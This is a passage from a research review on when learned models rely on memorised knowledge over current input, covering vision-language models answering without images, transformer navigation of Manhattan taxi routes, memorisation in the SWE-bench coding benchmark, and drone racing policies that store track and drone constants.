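A vision-language model may answer as if it had an image when none was provided. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.1 without images, in which researchers either asked only the question or also told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. The paper suggests that it uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it hasn't been told that the image is missing.

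Models' scores on questions without their images need a correction for lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) removed the images from 4,751 questions and gave the text to five models, including GPT-5.5. At least one model was right on 2,190 questions, or 46%. But if five models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Nearly half of these questions were multiple-choice, so some of the 46% may be lucky guesses rather than answers the text gave away.

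*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for chance with the formula

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than chance without the image, and 1 means that the image adds nothing. For a small model with 3 billion parameters, the uncorrected ratios were almost the same on two benchmarks, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. After the correction they were 0.27 and 0.66, so the image mattered much more on BLINK.

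Some newer benchmarks are hard to pass without the images. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model that was not given the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 in all three.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred images in seven steps, until no outlines remained, and recorded which answers never changed. On RePOPE, a set of questions on whether an object is in the picture, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and over 90% of these were correct.

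Getting the same answer after blurring does not prove that the model ignored the sharp picture. If it answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out, it will repeat all its original "no" answers, including those it reached by looking. Altering the picture so that the right answer changes avoids this problem.

### Lost in the encoder or overridden later

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to answer the question. When the model says that a five-legged animal has four legs, the encoder could have failed to represent the fifth leg, or the language model could have given the usual answer even though the encoder represented the leg.

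Some evidence suggests that the encoder loses visual information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compares the SigLIP encoder with a copy that was trained further as part of LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The copy did worse on all six visual tasks. However, several of these tasks involved separating objects from their background, and the results don't show that the encoder would miss a whole leg.

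Vo and colleagues tested whether a smaller version of LLaVA-OneVision represents the extra leg internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. Its accuracy was 95.26% on the vision encoder's output and 89.08% on the last layer of the language model. The full model scored 49.71%, no better than chance, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found a similar gap with simple shapes, where probes on the encoder were at least 99.47% accurate.

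The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 5,598 labelled pictures made for this one distinction. If the five-legged animals were the only pictures that had been edited, it could have learned to detect traces of editing. The full model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, while the probe scored 99.42%. Plain rectangles have no usual number, so prior knowledge is not the only reason the model fails to use what its encoder detects.

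Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures to track the count across the language model's layers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In about half of the altered pictures for which the model gave the usual count, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50%, before later layers shifted towards the usual one.

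To find out which layers affect the answer, they ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced its activations at the last text position, one layer at a time, with those from the altered picture. They measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the altered count, in logits (the scores a model gives each possible answer before they are converted to probabilities). Replacing activations in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The effect jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

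The final figure is the full effect of the altered picture, because at that point the swap replaces everything that determines the answer. A change of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the altered count against the usual one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. An extra leg therefore hardly affected the answer, even though a probe could often detect it. The weak effect in the middle layers is less conclusive, because the swap changed only one position and later layers could still take information about the ordinary picture from the others.

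Alzahrani and colleagues strengthened the network's attention to the ears or legs being counted, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points. Some of the needed information was therefore present but had too little influence. The 3.3-point gain is an upper estimate because they tried twelve settings and reported the best one for each model.

Vision-language models don't always favour prior knowledge over the picture. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour most objects of that kind are. The early layers favoured the usual colour, but by the last layer the models generally favoured the colour in the picture, even though the question was about the usual one. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses the same set of pictures and also describes vision as the default, although it analyses only examples where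 the model could give either colour on request. Colour may be easier to read than a count because it covers the whole object, while an extra leg takes up a small area and has to be counted with the others.

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of larger models, but the models' responses to a hint provide some evidence. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of four-legged and five-legged animals and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, so it could often see the extra leg once the hint ruled out the usual answer. With o4-mini, the share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy only reached 8.30%, so it mostly stopped giving the usual answer but still couldn't count the legs. Both accounts are therefore probably right for some models, and a high rate of usual answers isn't enough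 to tell which one applies.

### When the usual answer is the best guess

Relying on prior knowledge is sensible when the picture gives little information. Bayes' rule says how to combine the two:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a picture looks five-legged when the dog has five legs than when it has four. If one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, the odds of five legs before looking are 1 to 999. Suppose a blurred picture looks five-legged 60% of the time when the dog has five legs and 20% of the time when it has four. The ratio is then 3, and the odds become 3 to 999, a probability of 0.3%. The best answer is still "four", even though the picture looks more like five. For a sharp picture, the figures might be 99% and 0.01%, which gives a ratio of 9,900 and a probability of 91%.

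The table repeats the calculation for a test in which half the pictures are altered. It also includes Vo and colleagues' probe, whose accuracy of 95.26% corresponds to a ratio of about 20 if it makes both kinds of error equally often.

| Evidence for five legs | Likelihood ratio | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is altered | Probability if half are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 3 | 0.3% | 75% |
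| Probe on the encoder | about 20 | 2% | 95% |
| Sharp picture | 9,900 | 91% | 99.99% |

If a model's visual evidence were only as good as the probe's, it would be right to answer "four" in everyday use, but doing so would make it fail the altered-image test. The same reasoning may explain why the models in *CounterCount* gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, but only 22% to 36% of those with a part added. In ordinary photographs one leg often hides another, so seeing three legs is weak evidence that an animal has only three. Seeing five is stronger evidence of an extra leg, because a four-legged animal hardly ever looks as if it has five.

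But a sensible prior should change when the situation does. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had been digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. If one in ten images were altered, evidence as good as the probe's would make five legs 69% likely. The warning raised average accuracy on altered images by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. People scored 97.8% with the warning and almost as well without it, so the images were clear enough.

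## Street maps and code repositories recalled from training data

Besides single facts, a language model can memorise a whole layout, such as the streets of a city or the files of a software project. A model that receives only driving directions never observes the streets, so it has to store them in its weights, and the stored map may be inaccurate. A coding agent can list and open a project's files, but it may rely on recall instead.

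### Learning Manhattan from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW", but the models never received the map.

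"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained separate models on three datasets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes, and the second had 31 million "noisy" routes, which were shortest after random changes to the street lengths. The third had 91 million random walks.

Nearly 100% of the turns that the models ranked first were legal, meaning that a street left the intersection in that direction. For pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of these pairs.

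### Comparing two routes

Legal turns are weak evidence of an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it stores nothing about the board.

The tests compare which continuations a model accepts after two different routes. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. In the compression test, both routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after each. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after only one of the routes.

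In the distinction test, the two routes end at different intersections or have different destinations, so some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the model produces that are real.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
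|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes.

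Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes for each per-turn detour probability.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

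The size of the first training set implies that its routes average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of such routes have none. The shortest-path model completed 69%, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail. Its training, like that of the agents in the Frozen T-Maze, had rarely included situations off the best route.

### A wrong map or a lost position

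Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and concluded that its map was accurate and that its main problem was losing track of its position.

Researchers found a pattern of activations in the model for each intersection. From these patterns they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then replaced the pattern for the current intersection with the pattern for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection. It chose that turn in 8% of tests when they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the pattern unchanged. The model therefore uses the patterns to choose its turns.

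The network's patterns for different intersections overlap because it packs thousands of them into a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. This happened mostly late in long rides when the destination was still far away, a situation that is rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

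Their results also weaken the compression test as evidence of a bad map. They examined 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations showed the same, correct intersection after both routes. The model lost track of its position later, during the continuation. With the same routes but longer continuations, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

This defence doesn't extend to the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version. Both models had an internal signal for the direction of the destination. But the shortest-path model could not have found so many shortest routes from that signal alone, so it probably stores street information in a form that these probes miss, perhaps tied to particular routes. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive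 Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in small grids, where training on random walks produced a map-like representation and training on shortest paths produced a path-dependent strategy.

The random-walk model also had more parameters and far more training data than the shortest-path model. These differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the noisy model was as large as the random-walk model and trained on more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, yet its map was hardly better than the shortest-path model's.

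A model can also navigate better without having a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, but widening them hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues tested a narrower random-walk model with the same number of layers as the original. Its map was about as good as the original's, but it lost its position a third as often and completed 77.5% of the detoured rides.

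### Naming the faulty file from a bug report

SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The code and the fixes are public, so models may have trained on them.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a project's name and a bug report, without the code, and asked for the path of the file to change. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the developers had changed. The projects contain about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never be correct.

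The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, which had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified. The last column leaves out reports that contained file paths or import statements.

| Source of the reports | All reports (%) | Reports without paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer reports, same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 |
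| C# projects | 30 | 18 |

File paths in the reports therefore explain only a small part of o3's success, but the reports contain other hints. One report concerns RidgeClassifierCV, a class in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Someone who knows the library could name the file without having seen the bug. They would be recalling the project's layout, which is useful to a programmer, rather than a test answer.

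The drop from 76% to 59% within the same projects suggests that models also recall particular tasks, although newer bugs may be harder to locate. Liang and colleagues found better evidence in another experiment, where they gave models only the code just before each place the developers had changed. In 31.6% of the tasks, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the corrected passages word for word.

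In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) repeated the file test with and without a list of the project's files. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file.

| Information given | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | BeetleBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 72.8% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| Report and list of files | 83.6% | 87.2% | 68.6% |

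Without the file list, the model did about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on SWE-rebench, a regularly updated set of similar tasks. With the list, the difference disappeared. The SWE-rebench reports were evidently clear enough to identify a file, so the model mainly lacked knowledge of the layout. When it had to name every changed file, it still did worse on SWE-rebench, scoring 43% against 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The model may have recalled the SWE-bench Verified fixes, or the SWE-rebench fixes may involve more files.

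### Recalled fixes and newer benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each recalled details of a fix when given a short prompt. GPT-5.2, for example, gave the right file, method and new condition for a bug fix in Django, a web framework.

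However, recall can account for little of a score. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed tasks whose fixes had probably been in a model's training data, meaning that the model showed signs of having trained on the project and the fix was still in the code at the training cutoff. Removing these tasks lowered scores by 40% for models from 2023 but by only 5% for those from 2025. Newer models can apparently recall fixes but seldom need to. The remaining tasks still come from well-known projects, so recalling a project's layout could help with them.

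Replacing the benchmark has been difficult. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. Some of the broken tasks had hidden tests for requirements that the description never mentioned. A model that recalls the original fix can have an advantage on such tasks, because that fix passes the hidden tests.

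### When the agent can open the repository

An agent that can open the files doesn't need to recall where anything is. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether recall still matters by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They consistently renamed files, modules, classes and functions, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered definitions within files and rewrote some code without changing what it did, but kept the bugs and tests the same.

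| Model | Solved, original (%) | Solved, disguised (%) | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11 → 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 20 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 51 → 92 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2. For the two models with a full breakdown, more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one. It submitted the same fix both times, so recall had mainly reduced the amount of searching it needed to do.

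New names can also make code harder for a newcomer to understand, since "QuerySet" describes its purpose better than "LedgerSuite". To check whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions with it. This supports the explanation that the model had relied on familiarity with the older projects. But with so few tasks solved, a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the check could have missed a moderate effect.

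### Old paths in changed code

A recalled layout can be older or newer than the actual one. Wu and colleagues point out that training data usually include recent snapshots of a project, whereas SWE-bench gives the agent an older version. OpenAI describes a Django task in which GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter "edit_only" from a later release. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the task's code might predate that release. The recall helped because the hidden tests required the parameter, even though the task's report didn't explicitly ask for it.

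In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether an old path can mislead an agent. They renamed the file that needed fixing, left a small module at its old location that forwarded requests to the new one, and placed decoys that closely resembled the real file nearby. They also routed imports through chains of extra files and moved constants into separate data files. With all these changes, the average share of bugs that eight models fixed fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

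These changes would also slow down a programmer who had never seen the project, so the drop can't be attributed to memory alone. The headline results don't show how often an agent edited the wrong file because it recalled the old path.

If a file has moved, a coding agent that opens the old path gets an error and can search for the new one. A robot arm that closes its gripper on an empty spot may not get such a clear signal. Recall is more likely to mislead a coding agent when the old file still exists but the program no longer uses it. Researchers could set up this situation both in well-known projects and in projects created after the model was trained, which would help separate the effect of memory from the difficulty that the unused file adds.

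## Drone racing, where memorising the track or the drone can pay

Coding agents needed fewer actions when they could recall a project's layout, as long as it matched what they remembered. Drone racing teams deliberately make a similar trade-off. They usually know the course before the race and fly the same type of drone throughout, so they can store facts about both and use them to fly faster.

In a race, small four-rotor drones fly through square gates in a fixed order. A racing policy typically receives the drone's position relative to the next gate, its velocity, its orientation and how fast it is rotating. Many policies also receive the speed of each motor and the position of the gate after next. The policy then outputs motor commands, in some systems as often as 1,000 times a second.

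This input usually leaves out the drone's mass, the thrust of its motors and the delay between a camera image and the motors' response. If these never change in training, the policy's weights can encode commands that suit their values.

The gate positions are often stored both in a map and in the policy's weights. The drone's software uses the map to work out where the drone is, and an engineer can edit the map without retraining anything. A policy may receive the next gate's position as an input, but on a fixed course with eleven gates, the step from one gate to the next has only eleven possible values. The policy could use these values as labels for the stages of the course, much as some robot policies used a task number, and it might then fly wrongly if a gate moved.

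### A system fitted to one drone and one track

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions. On a 75-metre course with seven gates, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time by half a second.

Swift estimated its own motion with a stereo camera and inertial sensors. A neural network found the gates' corners in the camera images, and the software compared them with the map to correct the drone's estimated position. The policy received this estimate, the positions of the next gate's corners and its own previous command.

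The researchers kept the simulated drone's physical constants fixed. They trained a policy in simulation, flew it for about 50 seconds on the real course, and used a motion-capture system to measure how the real flight differed from the simulated one. They then added those differences to the simulator and continued training. The final weights suited this drone, this track, and the errors the drone's position estimates tended to have there.

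Swift may also have memorised the shape of the course. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it took tighter turns than the human pilots because it optimised over a longer stretch of track. The only gate in its input was the next one, so any information it used about later gates must have come from its weights. Its position indicated which part of the course it was on.

In simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap once the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or errors in the position estimates. Swift finished under all conditions. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. Given the same data on position errors, the other methods got further round the course, but only Swift finished reliably.

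Swift's perception system could fail if the lighting changed. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon, a drone researcher at Delft University of Technology, wrote that to beat people in any environment, a drone would also have to cope with wind, less clearly defined gates and other drones.

### The racers of 2025 and 2026

De Croon's group later built MonoRace, which won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, set a course of eleven gates and banned external tracking, so teams could not use Swift's method of fine-tuning. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone beat three human world champions, reached 28 metres per second and completed two laps in 16.56 seconds.

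MonoRace has one camera, inertial sensors and a stored map of the gates. The map is useful because the camera often can't locate the gates. In the fastest successful flight, the software found enough gate corners to calculate a position in only 963 of 1,620 images. In another flight, electrical interference corrupted most of the images. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before it hit the next.

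If someone moved a gate, the drone's response would depend on how far it had moved. The software looks for each gate corner within 100 pixels of where the map and the drone's estimated position place it. It would probably treat a small shift as an error in the estimated position, and correcting that error would steer the drone towards the gate's new location. With a larger shift, it would reject the corners as false detections and the drone would head for the old location. Bahnam and colleagues did not test this. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) notes that organisers of professional races can move gates between laps.

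MonoRace's camera angle changed more often than the course did, because the flexible mount shifted whenever the drone crashed or someone repaired it. The team stored the angle but measured it again each time. They flew the course with one of their safer policies, then adjusted the stored angle until the gates predicted by the map lined up with those in the images.

Other recent systems store different facts. *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that receives only camera images and has no map, so it must get any knowledge of gates it hasn't yet seen from its weights. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone with a stereo camera that was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena without motion capture. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes another system from Delft, which receives gate positions from a map but estimates many of the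 drone's constants during the flight. It flew on the same type of drone as MonoRace.

| System | Track | Drone's physical constants | Sensed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Map and weights | In the weights, fitted to one drone | Own motion and gates, with a stereo camera |
| MonoRace | Map and weights | In the weights, chosen to work over a range of values | Own motion and gates, with one camera; motor speeds |
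| SkyDreamer | Map, and probably weights | Many inferred in flight; delays in the weights | Outlines of gates, rotation rates, motor speeds |

In SkyDreamer, the simulator always delayed images by 33 milliseconds, during which the drone travels 0.7 metres at its top speed of 21 metres per second. If a new camera doubled the delay, the drone would travel 1.4 metres at that speed before each image arrived, but the policy would have learned to correct for only 0.7 metres.

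### The price of flying any drone

The simplest alternative to memorising a drone's constants is domain randomisation, which here means drawing new values for thrust, drag and motor response in each training episode.

A policy that has to work on drones of varying strength usually has to fly more slowly. A drone with sideways acceleration a can fly a turn of radius r at a speed of at most √(ar). If the acceleration could be up to 30% lower than expected, the policy has to take the turn at √0.7, or 84%, of the normal speed so that the weakest drone can make it. If the acceleration could be up to 10% lower, the figure is 95%.

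Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, compared specialised and general policies on two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one. For each drone, they trained four policies, each with the drone's measured constants varied by a different amount (0%, 10%, 20% or 30%). They also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. None of the policies had any memory, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

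The table shows how often each policy crashed in 1,000 simulated episodes and the average number of gates it passed in three real 12-second flights.

| Policy | 3-inch, simulated crashes | 3-inch, real gates passed | 5-inch, simulated crashes | 5-inch, real gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5.4% | 31.0 | 1.2% | 46.0 |
| Tuned, 30% variation | 0.0% | 37.0 | 0.1% | 41.7 |
| Tuned, 20% variation | 0.0% | 35.3 | 0.3% | 48.3 |
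| Tuned, 10% variation | 0.3% | 38.7 | 1.5% | 46.3 |
| Tuned, no variation | 0.6% | 5.7 | 2.0% | 9.7 |

The policies trained without variation were the fastest in simulation but soon missed a gate in reality, even on the drone they were tuned for. They had memorised the simulated drone's constants, which didn't match the real drone's closely enough. Some randomization is therefore worthwhile even for a team that will only fly one drone.

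More variation made the tuned policies slower. On the simulated 5-inch drone, average speed was 7% lower with 10% variation, 12% lower with 20% and 29% lower with 30%. The first two figures are close to what the turning calculation gives, but the last is much larger. In real flight, the best lap time was 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 in simulation.

The general policy passed 20% fewer gates than the best tuned policy on the 3-inch drone and 5% fewer on the 5-inch one. On the 5-inch drone, it beat the policy tuned with 30% variation, although it had also trained on much weaker drones. It may have used feedback to adjust to the stronger motors. But it also crashed more often in simulation, so it may have taken more risks.

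The tuned policies crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated episodes on the other drone. Even with 30% variation, the training ranges did not overlap. On the scale that Ferede and colleagues use for thrust per unit of mass, the smaller drone is at 14.3 and the larger one at 27.1, so the smaller drone's range ends at 18.6 and the larger drone's begins at 19.0.

MonoRace's team faced the same trade-off during the competition. Its fastest policy trained with 15% variation in thrust and top motor speed, while its most reliable one trained with 50% variation in thrust and 40% in top motor speed. The reliable policy took about 23 seconds for the course and completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. A policy that took about 17 seconds completed five of seven flights and crashed in the other two because of overloaded accelerometers. Randomization can't explain the whole difference in speed, because the team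 also limited how much reward the slower policies could earn by flying fast.

### Inferring the drone from its recent flight

A policy with memory can start cautiously, observe how the drone responds to its commands, and adjust, so it doesn't have to fly every possible drone the same way.

If the motors produce 20 newtons of upward thrust, a 1-kilogram drone accelerates upwards at 20/1 − 9.8 = 10.2 metres per second squared, and a 1.25-kilogram drone at 20/1.25 − 9.8 = 6.2. A single reading of position and velocity doesn't distinguish them, but after a tenth of a second their speeds differ by 0.4 metres per second. The change in speed reveals only the ratio of thrust to mass, so a heavier drone with proportionally stronger motors would look the same. That doesn't matter here, because the ratio determines the acceleration.

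SkyDreamer learns to make such inferences in simulation. Each training episode simulates a different drone, with most constants varied by up to 30% and the camera tilted by up to 5 degrees in each direction. The network carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next. It updates them 90 times a second from the outlines of the gates, the rotation rates, the motor speeds and its last command.

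During training, another part of the network has to predict the drone's true position, velocity and constants from the hidden state. The simulator supplies the true values, and the prediction errors train the network to keep the relevant information in that state. The policy chooses its commands from the same hidden state. In real flight the true values are unavailable, but the network needs them only for training.

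Verraest and colleagues tested the estimates on 20 simulated drones. Many of the estimates settled within 50 to 100 steps, or about a second, before the drone reached the first gate. The network estimated thrust and top motor speed well, and both strongly affect what it observes. It estimated the camera angles with a standard deviation of about 1 degree, compared with 2.9 for a guess based on the training range alone. Its estimates of drag were no better than guessing.

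In real flights on three small courses, SkyDreamer completed 75 laps without a crash. That count excludes one flight that the team aborted because the software failed to register that the drone had passed a gate. In another flight, the draining battery cut the top motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the training range. The network had trained only on drones whose constants stayed fixed during a flight, but its estimate of the top speed followed the drop, and the drone changed its path and completed all five laps.

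On a larger course, five of six flights succeeded. The sixth crashed, probably because the drone's camera angles were outside the training range. Inference lets a policy fly a wider range of drones, but it still depends on what the policy encountered in training.

Rapid motor adaptation, first developed for walking robots, splits this learning into two stages. First, a policy trains in simulation with a short summary of the true constants as an extra input. A second network then learns to predict that summary from recent observations and actions, and the policy uses this prediction when the robot is in use. Ferede and colleagues describe earlier work that applied a similar split to drones hovering nearly still.

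They also tried giving their racing policy past observations, past actions or even the true constants. None of these clearly improved its results, which they call unexpected, and they think longer training or different settings might change this. Feedback may already have compensated for much of what the policy didn't know about the drone. If the motors are weak, the drone falls below its intended path, and a policy without memory can observe this and increase the thrust. Their general policy passed as many gates with a nearly empty battery as with a full one. SkyDreamer's recovery is impressive, but SkyDreamer was not compared with a similar policy without memory, so it is unclear how much the inference contributed.

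### When memorising pays

Whether to memorise a fact depends on how likely it is to change. Suppose memorising saves g seconds per race while the fact holds and costs L seconds in a race where it has changed, both compared with a policy that reads the fact. If the chance of a change is p, the average gain is

(1 − p)·g − p·L

Memorising a fact saves time on average when p, the fraction of races in which the fact changes, is below g/(g + L). If memorising saves half a second (g) and a change loses 20 seconds (L), the threshold is 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%, which is one race in 41.

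We can roughly estimate when tuning is worthwhile for the two drones by counting gates instead of seconds. On the 5-inch drone, the best tuned policy passed 2.3 more gates than the general one. On the 3-inch drone, it passed only one gate in simulation, about 30 fewer than the general policy passed in reality. Tuning to the 5-inch drone therefore increases the expected number of gates passed if the chance of having to fly the 3-inch drone is below 2.3/32.3, or about 7%. For the best policy tuned to the 3-inch drone, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 15% for having to fly the 5-inch drone. These figures mix real and simulated flights and leave out the cost of a broken drone, which would lower both thresholds.

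Under the rule, a policy can safely memorise some facts about a drone but not others. All these simulators keep gravity constant, which is harmless for a drone that will only fly near the ground on Earth. The type of drone is also fairly safe to memorise when the competition supplies the hardware. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a recent US race in which every team had the same drone with a single camera. But the battery drains during every flight, so a policy that depends on the motor speed at full battery will always encounter a different speed.

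A memorised constant is also harmless if someone reliably checks it before each flight, which lowers p, or if the drone can detect a mismatch and land safely, which lowers L. Memorising can be the better design when sensing the fact is slow or unreliable, as with gates that the camera can't yet see.

### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule requires a value for p, which can't be estimated from training data if the designer kept the fact constant. Race experience improves the estimate only slowly. A team would need about 122 independent races without a change to be 95% confident that the chance of a change is below 2.4%.

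It also assumes that a change affects only one race. If nobody notices the change for k races, the loss is kL and the break-even point falls to g/(g + kL). With k = 10 and the figures above, this is 0.25%, a tenth of the original value. A crash at the first gate is easy to notice, but a drone that has become slightly slower or passes closer to the gates may fly for weeks before anyone investigates.

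Reusing the policy elsewhere also changes p. A policy tuned to the 5-inch drone may suit the team that trained it, but for someone who installs it on a 3-inch drone, the chance of a change is 100%. That person may not know which constants the weights contain, especially if the original team never listed them.

In an average, forty savings of half a second cancel out one loss of 20 seconds. This is reasonable for lap times in an empty hall, but not if the loss could be an injured spectator. Minimax regret training, used in the cheese mazes, avoids this by minimising the worst-case regret. A team can also set a limit on acceptable harm first and compare lap times only among the policies that meet it.

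## Tests that tell reading from remembering

A racing team can judge whether a memorised constant is worth the risk only if it knows the policy has memorised it, and it can't tell that from a training score. Researchers have several tests for this, which differ in the resources they need and in what they can show.

| Test | What a clear result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the training data | Which facts a policy could have memorised | Whether it did |
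| Removing an input | Whether the behaviour depends on that input | What the policy uses the input for |
| Moving one object | How far the action follows the object | Why it doesn't follow further |
| Probing activations | Whether the network carries the variable | Whether the variable affects the action |
| Editing activations | Whether one part of the network affects the action | Whether other parts do the same job |
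| Fine-tuning weights | How easily the behaviour changes | Whether the ability was there before |

### Why success rates are weak evidence

Most benchmarks report how often a policy still succeeds after something changes. This success rate doesn't distinguish an arm that reaches for an object's old position from one that finds the object and then drops it, because both count as failures.

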